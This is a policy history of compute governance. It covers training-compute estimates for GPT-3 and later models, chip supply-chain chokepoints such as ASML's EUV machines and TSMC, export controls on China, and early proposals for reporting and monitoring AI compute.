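OpenAI gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³, in its paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, could perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. If it did useful work at 35% of that speed, it would perform about 109 trillion a second, or 9.4 × 10¹⁸ a day. Training GPT-3 would then take some 33,000 chip-days, or about a month on 1,000 chips. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a similar estimate, based on measured speeds, of 34 days on 1,024 chips.

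Real runs can take longer. Meta trained a model of the same size on about 1,000 A100s in late 2021. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, the run took 56 days. At the speed the chips reportedly achieved, it should have taken about 34. Meta's logbook shows that engineers were on call to keep the run going.

A thousand A100s fit in 125 servers and draw a little under a megawatt. They would take up a small part of an ordinary commercial data center, and a satellite could not pick them out. The most likely traces would be the purchase of the chips or a cloud company's rental records. Someone who wanted to attract less notice could use 100 chips for 11 months, but with ten chips the run would last nine years. Using fewer chips to hide a run therefore makes it take longer, which is a serious disadvantage in a field that changes so quickly.

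A developer that already has a huge cluster can hide a training run among its other work. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes a training system, reports that 12,288 chips could complete a GPT-3-sized run in 1.75 days. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a run that short.

The cloud computing used to train GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, thought this outside estimate more accurate than their own deliberately low figure of $1.65 million. That price excluded amateurs like the two students who copied GPT-2 with $50,000 of donated computing, but hundreds of companies and nearly any government could have paid it.

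Training compute kept growing after GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts Google's 2022 model PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's total. At the same rate per chip, training it would take about 2,900 A100s three months.

### Firms and universities

If compute limited who could do leading research, it should have affected who published that research. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) looked for such an effect in 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019.

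Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's unexpected success in 2012 as a natural experiment. To estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without the deep learning boom, they combined the publication records of conferences on subjects such as mobile computing, where AlexNet's success had little effect. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

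Ahmed and Wahed called the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities a "compute divide." Their evidence for the divide is stronger than their evidence that compute caused it. They found that the firms wrote more about deep learning, which needs a lot of computation, but the firms also had private datasets and were hiring professors. The top universities gained nearly as much as the firms, though few had comparable clusters. Many of their researchers worked with companies that had them, and the companies presumably wanted the researchers' skills in return.

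Most of the papers the study counts have nothing to do with building the most powerful model. But the study suggests that the field was becoming less open to newcomers than it had seemed when AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards.

### The same result for less

Hernandez himself supplied some of the best evidence against relying on compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of newer image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months due purely to better algorithms. In machine translation, the computation required had fallen 61-fold in three years.

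The 44-fold figure is somewhat uncertain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. But Hernandez and Brown thought they were probably underestimating overall progress, because their method cannot measure ideas that make something possible for the first time.

Nobody has shown that language models improve at the same pace as image classifiers. If their rate did apply to GPT-3, the compute needed to train it would halve every 16 months and fall about 23-fold over six years, to some 1,500 chip-days. Two servers with eight A100s each could then finish the run in three months. An authority that could have noticed the original purchase of chips would be unlikely to notice the purchase of two servers, and any limit fixed in FLOP would gradually stop covering the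 systems it was meant for.

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 and estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much "effective" compute as those in 2012. Someone with two servers would therefore remain far behind the leaders. This is reassuring for anyone trying to watch the most advanced developers, but much less so for anyone trying to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, because the compute needed to achieve that ability keeps falling.

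### Could the growth last?

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET made a different objection, that developers would soon run out of money and chips. They projected OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling forward and found that the largest model would cost more than $450 million to train by the end of 2021. By October 2024 it would take a larger share of the economy than the Apollo program did in its peak year, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the entire US gross domestic product. Halving the price of computing every two years would only delay this last point to May 2027.

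The supply of chips would run short even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated generously that 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year, and found that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would need all of them for three years. Coordinating so many chips would also be difficult, because they would spend more and more time passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms, and recommended attracting and training talented researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power.

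They were right that the trend could not last, and GPT-3 had already fallen below it. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes growth as slower in the early 2020s than in the decade before. But developers kept scaling up. Epoch AI, the research institute that Sevilla directs, reports in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, for a total increase of 10,000-fold. It has doubled every 5.2 months, which is slower than OpenAI's trend but slightly faster than Sevilla and colleagues' rate for ordinary models.

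The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. On the trend that Lohn and Musser criticized, the largest run would have reached this size in the autumn of 2022, almost three years earlier. Leading companies now often keep such figures secret, so there may well have been bigger runs since.

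Training Grok 4 in 100 days would have taken about 530,000 A100s working at the rate assumed for GPT-3. Newer chips are several times faster, but a frontier run still takes a very large installation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems had more than 100,000 AI chips and hardware worth billions of dollars. The largest data center known to Epoch AI in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the successor to the A100. The biggest sites were approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and took about two years to build. Nobody could hide an installation that large in the corner of a commercial data center, and only a few companies and governments could pay for one.

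The limits that Lohn and Musser described may still slow the growth. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months by around 2027, beyond which a longer run probably isn't worthwhile. Developers would then need even more chips to keep up the same pace. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training compute. The leading laboratories have grown faster than the supply because others hold much of the world's AI compute. Once the laboratories have taken a much larger share, as Epoch AI expects within a few years, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

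## How did analysts find chokepoints in chip production?

Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier training runs need, and those companies rely on even fewer suppliers. Between 2018 and 2021, analysts traced this supply chain in search of chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that denying access to one would stop all later stages or delay them for a long time. Most analysts wanted to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China. Researchers interested in limiting dangerous AI everywhere later used their findings.

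### From a design to a finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon with up to billions of transistors, the tiny switches that perform its calculations. Making one often takes more than 1,000 steps and at least 70 border crossings, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a CSET study by Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021).

Chip production begins with design. Engineers decide what the chip should do, plan a circuit that does it, and turn the plan into a physical layout of transistors and wires. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, AMD is its main competitor in graphics processors, and Google designs its own TPUs. A newcomer needs more than a fast processor, because developers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips. In 2019 Jingjia Micro, China's only significant designer of standalone graphics processors, had sales of $36 million. Chips that only do AI calculations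 can be easier to design. Khan and colleagues judged that one of them, Huawei's Ascend 910, could compete with the leading products, but Huawei relied on a Taiwanese factory to make it.

Chip designers use software called electronic design automation, or EDA, because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. American companies, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence, had 96% of the EDA market in 2019, although it accounts for only 1.5% of the supply chain's value. New competitors are slow to enter the market, partly because the software has to match each factory's manufacturing process. EDA companies therefore need detailed technical data from chipmakers, who have little reason to share it with an unproven supplier.

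The designer sends the layout to a factory, or fab, which builds many copies of the chip at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine deposits a film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A photolithography machine then shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The exposed photoresist dissolves, and an etching machine carves the same pattern into the film below. Other machines then clean and flatten the surface, and the process repeats for each new layer, sometimes dozens of times.

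Some companies, such as Intel, have traditionally made chips they design themselves. Others are foundries, which make chips for outside customers. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's leading chips. A new factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion. It also needs experienced engineers, because an error in any layer can ruin a chip, and engineers learn to avoid errors mostly by running a factory for years.

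Fabs buy their machines from another group of specialists, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Companies from the United States, Japan and Europe sold 96% of fab equipment in 2019. These suppliers are hard to displace because each type of machine requires its own difficult technology, and a chipmaker would risk a multibillion-dollar factory by trying an untested machine.

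In the last stage, packaging, workers and machines cut the wafer into chips, connect each one to external wiring, seal it in a case and test it. Packaging takes a lot of labor and is the easiest stage to enter. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China are among the largest specialists, and Chinese companies had 21% of the outsourced market in 2018. AI chips are harder to package than most because the processor has to sit very close to stacks of fast memory. TSMC does much of this packaging itself, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in large quantities.

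### Hwang's early account

Tim Hwang, then affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, connected the chip industry to the control of AI before most others. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that studies of AI's effects on society usually mentioned faster computers only as a reason for recent progress. He thought they should also examine who made the hardware and where.

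He found that Nvidia had 72.8% of the market for graphics processors in the third quarter of 2017, and AMD had the rest. TSMC had 59% of the foundry market in 2016, followed by GlobalFoundries with 11%, UMC with 9% and China's SMIC with 6%. These shares are only a rough guide to AI chips, because the graphics figures included millions of cards for gamers and the foundry figures left out Samsung and Intel, which also made chips of their own design. Still, they showed that most AI developers relied on Nvidia, an American designer, which in turn relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer.

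China was weak in chip production but was trying to catch up. It accounted for 57% of world chip consumption in 2014, much of it in products for export, but had only about 6% of the most advanced fabs in 2015. A 2014 government plan called for $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private investment and for leadership across the supply chain by 2030. Roughly 40% of the new fabs due to open worldwide between 2017 and 2020 were in China, and Chinese companies were hiring senior people from TSMC and UMC. The United States had responded by blocking Chinese purchases of chip companies, including Lattice Semiconductor in 2017.

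Hwang concluded that governments would find it hard to control AI research, software or specialists, but might be able to control computing hardware, because few companies made it, in large factories that were hard to move. He expected governments to use export controls and trade policy, subsidies for domestic chipmakers, and perhaps regulations on the design of machine learning hardware.

He also saw two limits. First, specialized chips would let people run trained models on phones, cars and drones, even while training stayed in a few large data centers, so control of hardware would be much stronger before a model's release than after it. Second, the leverage might not last, because researchers could find ways to train models with fewer examples and less computation. He suspected that worries about access to hardware would give them a reason to try.

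Hwang's paper showed that few companies made the chips, but it barely covered the companies that supplied the factories. It also did not measure how much worse a developer would do with older or less specialized chips.

### The price of using the wrong chip

In CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann examined whether a developer could train the same model almost as cheaply on ordinary processors as on AI chips. If so, Nvidia's market share would not matter.

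A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, is good at varied tasks that depend on one another. Training a neural network mostly means doing an enormous number of similar, independent multiplications, so an AI chip does many of them at the same time. It can also use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to process, and keeps data where the processor can reach it quickly.

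Khan and Mann concluded that AI chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs at AI tasks. They equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of improvement in CPUs. Specialization had also become more worthwhile as Moore's law slowed. When CPUs improved quickly, a company could spend years designing a specialized chip only for the next CPUs to nearly match it.

The chip's generation matters too. The industry names each generation after a nominal transistor size in nanometers (billionths of a meter), and a smaller number means a newer chip. Each generation fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the last, and smaller transistors use less electricity. In 2020 the newest generation was 5 nm. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) estimated how much more chips would cost a country to use if others kept it from making newer generations.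 A ban on making chips of 16 nm and below would leave it with chips that cost about 5 times as much to use as 5 nm chips. The ratio would rise to 13 with a ban at 28 nm and to 25 with a ban at 45 nm.

These ratios show that old chips can substitute for new ones, though poorly, while fissile material has no substitute. If the chips and electricity for a training run cost $100 million on 5 nm hardware, they would cost $1.3 billion with a penalty of 13. A large country could pay that for one important project, but it would struggle to keep up with competitors who spent the same amount on newer chips.

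### Ninety-four chipmakers, then three

Old chips would remain a burden to China only if it could not make new ones. For each generation of chips, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) counts the companies that, as of 2019, could make that generation or a newer one, or planned to.

| Generation | Start of mass production | Chipmakers able or planning to make it or better |
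|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 |

The last three companies at the leading edge of chipmaking were TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and Intel's 5 nm production was still a plan. Others had dropped out because each generation cost more to develop and build, so a chipmaker needed ever larger sales to recover those costs.

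SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had just begun making small numbers of 14 nm chips, about five years behind the leaders. State subsidies equaled more than 40% of its revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with 1% to 3% for TSMC, Samsung and Intel. It had also hired perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan. Even so, China's main national chip fund had committed only $18.8 billion by 2018, while TSMC alone was investing $34 billion in new fabs. Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's fab capacity by volume, but only about 3% when Khan and Flynn gave more weight to advanced chips.

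They proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop selling China the equipment for making chips of 45 nm and below. These three countries had more than 90% of the equipment market, and China had about 2%. Democracies would keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial uses but refuse sales for military use or repressive surveillance. They argued, as Flynn's earlier paper had, that the equipment controls had to come first. Otherwise, Chinese customers cut off from foreign chips would buy from SMIC and fund its growth.

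Khan and Flynn estimated that equipment controls would eventually cut China's share of world capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its quality-weighted share from 3% to 0.2%. The estimate assumes that Chinese fabs could not keep their existing machines running without help from the foreign makers. The main precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company that was starting up a new $6 billion memory-chip factory in 2018 when the United States restricted sales to it. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff at once, and Fujian Jinhua halted production. But a factory that is still installing its machines needs its suppliers more than an established one does, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen to SMIC.

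### The only maker of EUV machines

In December 2019 CSET identified photolithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Photolithography prints the circuit pattern, and finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The best machines of the previous type shine 193 nm light through water to sharpen the image. Chipmakers can use them for chips down to about 7 nm by printing the same layer in several passes.

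Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the 193 nm used by the previous generation. ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that makes them commercially. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb light of this wavelength, so the machine operates in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Khan and colleagues report that a machine contains 100,000 parts and two kilometers of hosing.

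ASML became the sole supplier of EUV machines because the technology took decades and large investments from other companies to develop. Nikon of Japan, which still competes with ASML in older machines, gave up on EUV. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML's research because their own progress relied on it. Chipmakers also have to learn how to use the machines. TSMC had to experiment extensively before it could mass-produce chips using EUV with few enough errors.

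ASML's EUV machines use mirrors from Zeiss and laser amplifiers from Trumpf, both German companies, and a light source developed by an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The Dutch government therefore isn't the only one that can interrupt production. In 2019, under pressure from the United States, it decided not to renew the license ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China.

Khan reported CSET's estimate that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed. The Chinese lithography company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment said it had a machine for 90 nm chips, but Chinese fabs weren't using it for mass production. This made EUV a strong candidate for control, but a country without it could still make 7 nm chips on older machines, and staying one generation behind 5 nm would raise costs by less than a factor of two. For a larger effect, governments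 would have to control the older machines too, which Nikon also sells.

### When a small market is a chokepoint

A small number of suppliers does not by itself give anyone control. American companies were the only makers of wafer-marking systems, which use lasers to put an identifying mark on each wafer. But the world market for them was worth $500,000 in 2019, and Khan and colleagues thought China could easily develop the machines. Withholding them would cause a short delay at most.

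A usable chokepoint has to be slow to replace, as EUV machines are, and have no good substitute. Few companies make spin-coating machines, which spread liquids across a wafer, but chipmakers need them for little besides applying photoresist. Copper-plating machines come only from the United States and Taiwan, but other techniques can deposit copper for some purposes.

Design software is a harder case because people can copy it, even though it is more concentrated in one country than any other major part of the chain and designers cannot do without it. Khan preferred controls on machines and materials, and treated restrictions on Chinese designers' access to this software as a fallback. Photoresist has an unusual advantage as a chokepoint because fabs use it up and have to keep buying more. Withholding it would affect existing fabs much sooner than withholding new machines.

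Finally, every government whose companies make the item has to agree. If the United States alone restricted a machine that Japan also made, Chinese buyers would switch to the Japanese supplier, and the American company would lose money it could have spent on research. Khan therefore advised using controls only when all the producing countries took part and China could not make the item itself. He wanted the main chip-producing countries to form a new group, because the Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia and might take too long to agree. If the Netherlands refused to restrict lithography machines, he suggested, the United States and Japan could lead controls on other equipment, such as the most precise etching machines.

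Advanced lithography machines have fewer manufacturers than the goods covered by nuclear export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, is a group of governments that agree on rules for exporting nuclear material, equipment and related dual-use goods. Each item it controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only one company makes EUV lithography machines, and only two make the previous generation of advanced lithography machines. A group trying to restrict EUV would therefore have fewer companies to watch and fewer governments to persuade than nuclear exporters have for any item on their list.

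But control depends on more than the number of manufacturers. Six companies in friendly countries may be easier to restrict than two in rival ones. Nuclear technology is also much older. If Kemp is right, a state can build basic centrifuges itself and use them to enrich uranium for a bomb. A chipmaker with basic equipment can make only old chips, which leave its customers with a large cost disadvantage. Chip controls thus benefit both from the small number of suppliers and from customers' need for nearly the newest chips. They would lose the second benefit if someone could build a dangerous AI system with old chips.

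### Earlier controls on computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee that limited sales of strategic goods, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. The bloc responded partly by building copies of IBM's System/360, a popular American line of mainframes. CoCom dissolved in 1994.

The United States kept its own controls on fast computers. As Hwang explains, it sorted countries into tiers and required a government review before companies could sell computers above a certain speed to some countries. Officials measured that speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1998, American exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including Russia and China.

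In 1999 an ordinary desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, passed that limit. Apple promoted this in a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the machine. The government kept raising the limit, which reached 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002, 95 times the figure four years earlier.

The controls applied to finished computers, which many companies could assemble from processors sold by the million. A buyer who could not get one large machine could also connect many small ones. Computing power also grew faster than the demands of the calculations that worried officials. American scientists had designed the first nuclear weapons with desk calculators and punched-card machines. By the 1990s, a limit low enough to keep useful computers from weapons designers would also have covered machines used in offices and schools.

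In 2015 the United States stopped sales of advanced processors to several Chinese research sites associated with Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The next year China introduced an even faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese-designed processors. China had begun developing those processors years before, so the restriction did not start the project, but it gave China another reason to stop relying on foreign suppliers. This outcome supports Khan and Flynn's view that chip controls work poorly against a country that can still make its own chips.

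Controls on lithography machines avoid some of these difficulties. No consumer product will outperform an EUV machine, and a hundred older machines connected together cannot match its precision. A limit on the speed of AI chips would be more vulnerable, because chips improve every year and buyers can link thousands of them. Regulators would have to keep updating the limit, and each time they would have to choose whether to keep a country behind the leaders or to keep a particular amount of computation out of its reach.

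### National advantage and arms control

Khan, Mann and Flynn mostly wanted to keep China behind the leaders in chip production. They thought China might use advanced chips for new weapons, surveillance and repression, and that democracies would be safer if they controlled the supply. They did not aim to slow AI development everywhere. Their proposals did not limit how much computation American companies could use, and Khan recommended subsidies for new American fabs and more public money for chip research.

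The analysts studying chip production had ties to people concerned with AI risk. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for research on the dangers of advanced AI. Flynn had worked at the Oxford program that Dafoe led. These ties help explain how findings about trade with China reached people thinking about treaties and safety rules.

Sastry and colleagues later credited Hwang as one of the first to point out the importance of compute and cited Khan and Mann on the advantages of AI chips. They argued that compute suits regulation because it is easier to detect and withhold than data or algorithms, inspectors can measure it, and few companies supply it.

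The same facts about suppliers matter whether the goal is national advantage or arms control, but the politics are different. A country seeking an advantage needs the agreement of a few allies, whereas arms control also has to bind the countries that own the chokepoints. If the United States used Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories only to restrict China, American companies could go on training ever larger models. An authority responsible for every country could use the concentration of suppliers to keep track of advanced chips. Its register could begin with the records of very few companies, such as where ASML has delivered its EUV machines and how many wafers TSMC has processed for each customer.

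The two purposes can also conflict. A country harmed by a chokepoint has a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, an international authority can no longer rely on that chokepoint. China would have good reason to distrust a safety agreement based on controls that others first designed to hold it back. The United States acted on much of this research in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

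### Concentration in 2026

The most important chokepoint still existed in 2026. Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*, drawing on Reuters, reports that ASML remained the only maker of commercial EUV machines. Two American startups, Substrate and xLight, had attracted hundreds of millions of dollars to develop alternatives, and xLight also had backing from the Trump administration. The United States evidently did not want to rely on a single Dutch company indefinitely.

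ASML was selling as much as it could make. According to ASML, its net sales rose from €28.3 billion in 2024 to €32.7 billion in 2025, although the number of new lithography machines it sold fell from 380 to 300. It ended 2025 with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that equipment sales to China fell in 2025 because of American and Dutch export rules. Demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss, which fits Khan and Flynn's prediction that equipment makers would find other customers.

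Chip manufacturing had become more concentrated since Hwang wrote, with TSMC's share of foundry revenue reaching about 70% in 2025. Chip design had become somewhat less concentrated, as Google, Amazon and others used more of their own AI chips alongside Nvidia's. But TSMC also made most of those chips, so competition among designers did little to reduce reliance on one manufacturer. TSMC still made most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, where a war or blockade could interrupt the supply for everyone.

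China was also trying to make its own EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly hoped for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to turn a prototype into a machine that chipmakers could use for mass production. If China meets the 2030 estimate, it will have taken slightly less than the decade that CSET gave as a minimum in 2021.

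A Chinese machine would also need photomasks, photoresists and inspection tools good enough to use with it. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Ashley Lin points out that the United States and its partners control many of these lesser-known inputs. China would have to replace most of them before it could make the most advanced chips independently. Until then, it would have to keep buying them from countries that might stop selling.

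## What did the first compute governance proposals say?

By 2020 it was clear that frontier training took many chips and that very few companies could make them, but much less clear what governments should do about chips after they were sold. Over the next three years, researchers went from suggesting that developers voluntarily report their computation to designing a system for inspecting individual chips.

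### The AI triad

In August 2020, Ben Buchanan of CSET helped bring compute to policymakers' attention with his paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The paper sums up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Unlike Dafoe's 2018 list of inputs, the triad leaves out talent and money, which affect a training run mostly through the three it includes.

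The division into algorithms, data and compute is useful because each part suggests different policies. A government that thinks algorithms matter most will compete for researchers, one that favors data will argue about privacy and access to records, and one that favors compute will look at chip factories and export rules. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, Buchanan complained that policymakers paid much attention to data and algorithms but treated compute as "a boring commodity." He thought it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations."

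The triad is a way of sorting policies rather than a plan for controlling anything, but Buchanan soon had a chance to act on his ideas when he joined the White House in 2021. He said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that work on the October 2022 chip controls began when a small group of officials arrived there that year.

### Counting a developer's computation

In April 2020, four months before the triad, Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues had published more practical ideas about hardware in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could prove claims about their own work. A company may say that it protects its users' data or that a project used a certain amount of computation, but outsiders usually cannot check.

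One suggestion was to build security features into AI chips. Some ordinary processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that protects the data and programs inside it even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. iPhones use one to store their owners' facial recognition data. A computer can also use a secret key to sign a statement about which software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it, which is called remote attestation. In 2020, AI chips generally had no enclaves. In one experiment with an ordinary processor, training a small model inside an enclave took about 5% longer and made the model slightly less accurate.

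Brundage and his colleagues thought a future AI chip might be able to guarantee that a model would never leave it, which would make the model's weights much harder to copy. However, chip designers might have to pay for new security work with every generation of chips, and researchers had already found ways to break some secure enclaves.

The other suggestion was to measure compute more precisely. Developers sometimes reported how much computation a project had used, but they had no standard way of counting it. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, and developers who start from somebody else's trained model may or may not count the computation used to train it. The report recommended that at least one laboratory account in great detail for all the computation in a single project, and then say whether others could do the same.

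With such figures, an auditor could compare the computation a company reported with what its chips could have done. Suppose a company has 1,000 A100s for 100 days. At the speed assumed earlier for GPT-3, they could do about 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP of useful work. A training run the size of GPT-3 would take a third of that, so if the company reported only one such run, the auditor would ask about the other two-thirds.

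The method resembles material accountancy, but an auditor can infer less from the gap. Plutonium missing from a plant must be somewhere, unless the measurements are wrong, whereas unused computing time is gone. The unreported two-thirds could have gone to a secret model, failed experiments, or customers using an older model, or it could have gone unused. The auditor could ask what happened to it but would need other evidence to check the answer.

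Employees could also use the figures, since a record of where the computing power went would make it harder for a company to hide a large project from them, as Google had hidden Dragonfly.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed a modest, voluntary scheme, with no general duty to report compute in full. It left open who should see the reports, since companies have trade secrets to protect and government laboratories have security to consider. It noted that large cloud companies, which rent out computers in their data centers, already checked their customers' identities and could do more to detect misuse of AI. If a few of these companies adopted a reporting standard, it could cover a large share of AI development.

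### Monitoring from public information

In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments collect their own information about AI. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because governments lacked detailed and timely data about it. They wanted permanent teams of officials to test products for bias, follow results on standard benchmarks, and track which areas of research were growing.

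Compute was only one item on this list. Officials would read research papers and estimate how much computation each result had taken, as Amodei and Hernandez had done at OpenAI. They would also track how much talent, data, computing power and chip-making capacity each company or country had. Because the abilities of language models tend to grow with training compute, Whittlestone and Clark thought a government that knew who was using the most compute could get early warning of who was about to build the most capable models.

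The proposal required very little of companies. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could get, though companies might privately share information about security threats. This made the plan easy to accept and cheap to start. But it also meant that officials could learn about a training run only if the developer published enough about it, which any company could choose not to do. By 2023, OpenAI had stopped disclosing the size and compute of its leading model.

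More recent proposals would make reporting compulsory. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for developers to report their models' capabilities, any incidents, and their hardware stockpiles, and for legal protection for employees who raise concerns. Otherwise, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

### Powers that the United States already had

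A government might not need a new law to do some of this. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and colleagues reviewed ten existing American powers in GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* (2021), published by the center that Dafoe had led at Oxford. They ranked the powers by how likely the government was to use each on AI for explicit national security purposes:

1. federal research spending
2. restrictions on foreign investment
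3. export controls
4. visa vetting
5. extended visa pathways
6. secrecy orders
7. screening of research before publication
8. the Defense Production Act
9. antitrust enforcement
10. the "born secret" doctrine

The last of these comes from nuclear law, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. Treating AI research this way would be extreme, as much of it was already public, so it is not surprising that this option is at the bottom of the list.

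Only a few of these powers apply directly to compute. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company ships chips or chip-making equipment abroad. Investment rules let the government block foreign purchases of American chip companies, as it did with Lattice Semiconductor. Officials learn little from either about what a company inside the United States does with its chips.

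The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad authority over industry, including the power to demand information, could help with that. President Biden used it in October 2023 to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) ranks existing powers by how useful they would be for overseeing advanced AI, and names the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising. The two rankings do not really conflict, because a power can be useful even if it is unlikely to be used.

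The US government has also applied export law to AI models, not just chips. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic concluded it had to shut the models down for everyone, and that public access to Fable 5 returned only on June 30. The government could restrict access because Anthropic ran the models on computers that Anthropic controlled, but the order could not have recalled a model whose weights were already public.

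### How the field got its name

It is unclear who coined the term "compute governance," but it was in use by June 2021, when Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier compiled "Some AI Governance Research Ideas" from suggestions by researchers at GovAI. One group of questions was about compute governance, including whether the companies that provide computing power could serve as a point of control. A cloud company already knows who is renting its chips, how many, and for how long, because it bills for them. It could therefore notice a very large training run without looking at the customer's data or model. The list was meant to give new researchers something to work on and did not specify what the company should report or to whom.

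Lennart Heim, a computer engineer, took up the subject that autumn in four online posts called "Transformative AI and Compute." Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Heim explained what compute is and considered how its supply might grow, and he titled the third post "Compute Governance and Conclusions." He argued that compute was unusually suitable for governance, for much the same reasons he later gave in the 2024 paper with Sastry. He also worked with Sevilla on the study of training compute.

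In April 2023 Baker thanked "the broader compute governance field" in his acknowledgments without explaining what it was. The term had therefore become common sometime between late 2021 and 2023. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines compute governance as using compute to pursue AI policy goals, including limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other countries. Some of these goals have little to do with arms control.

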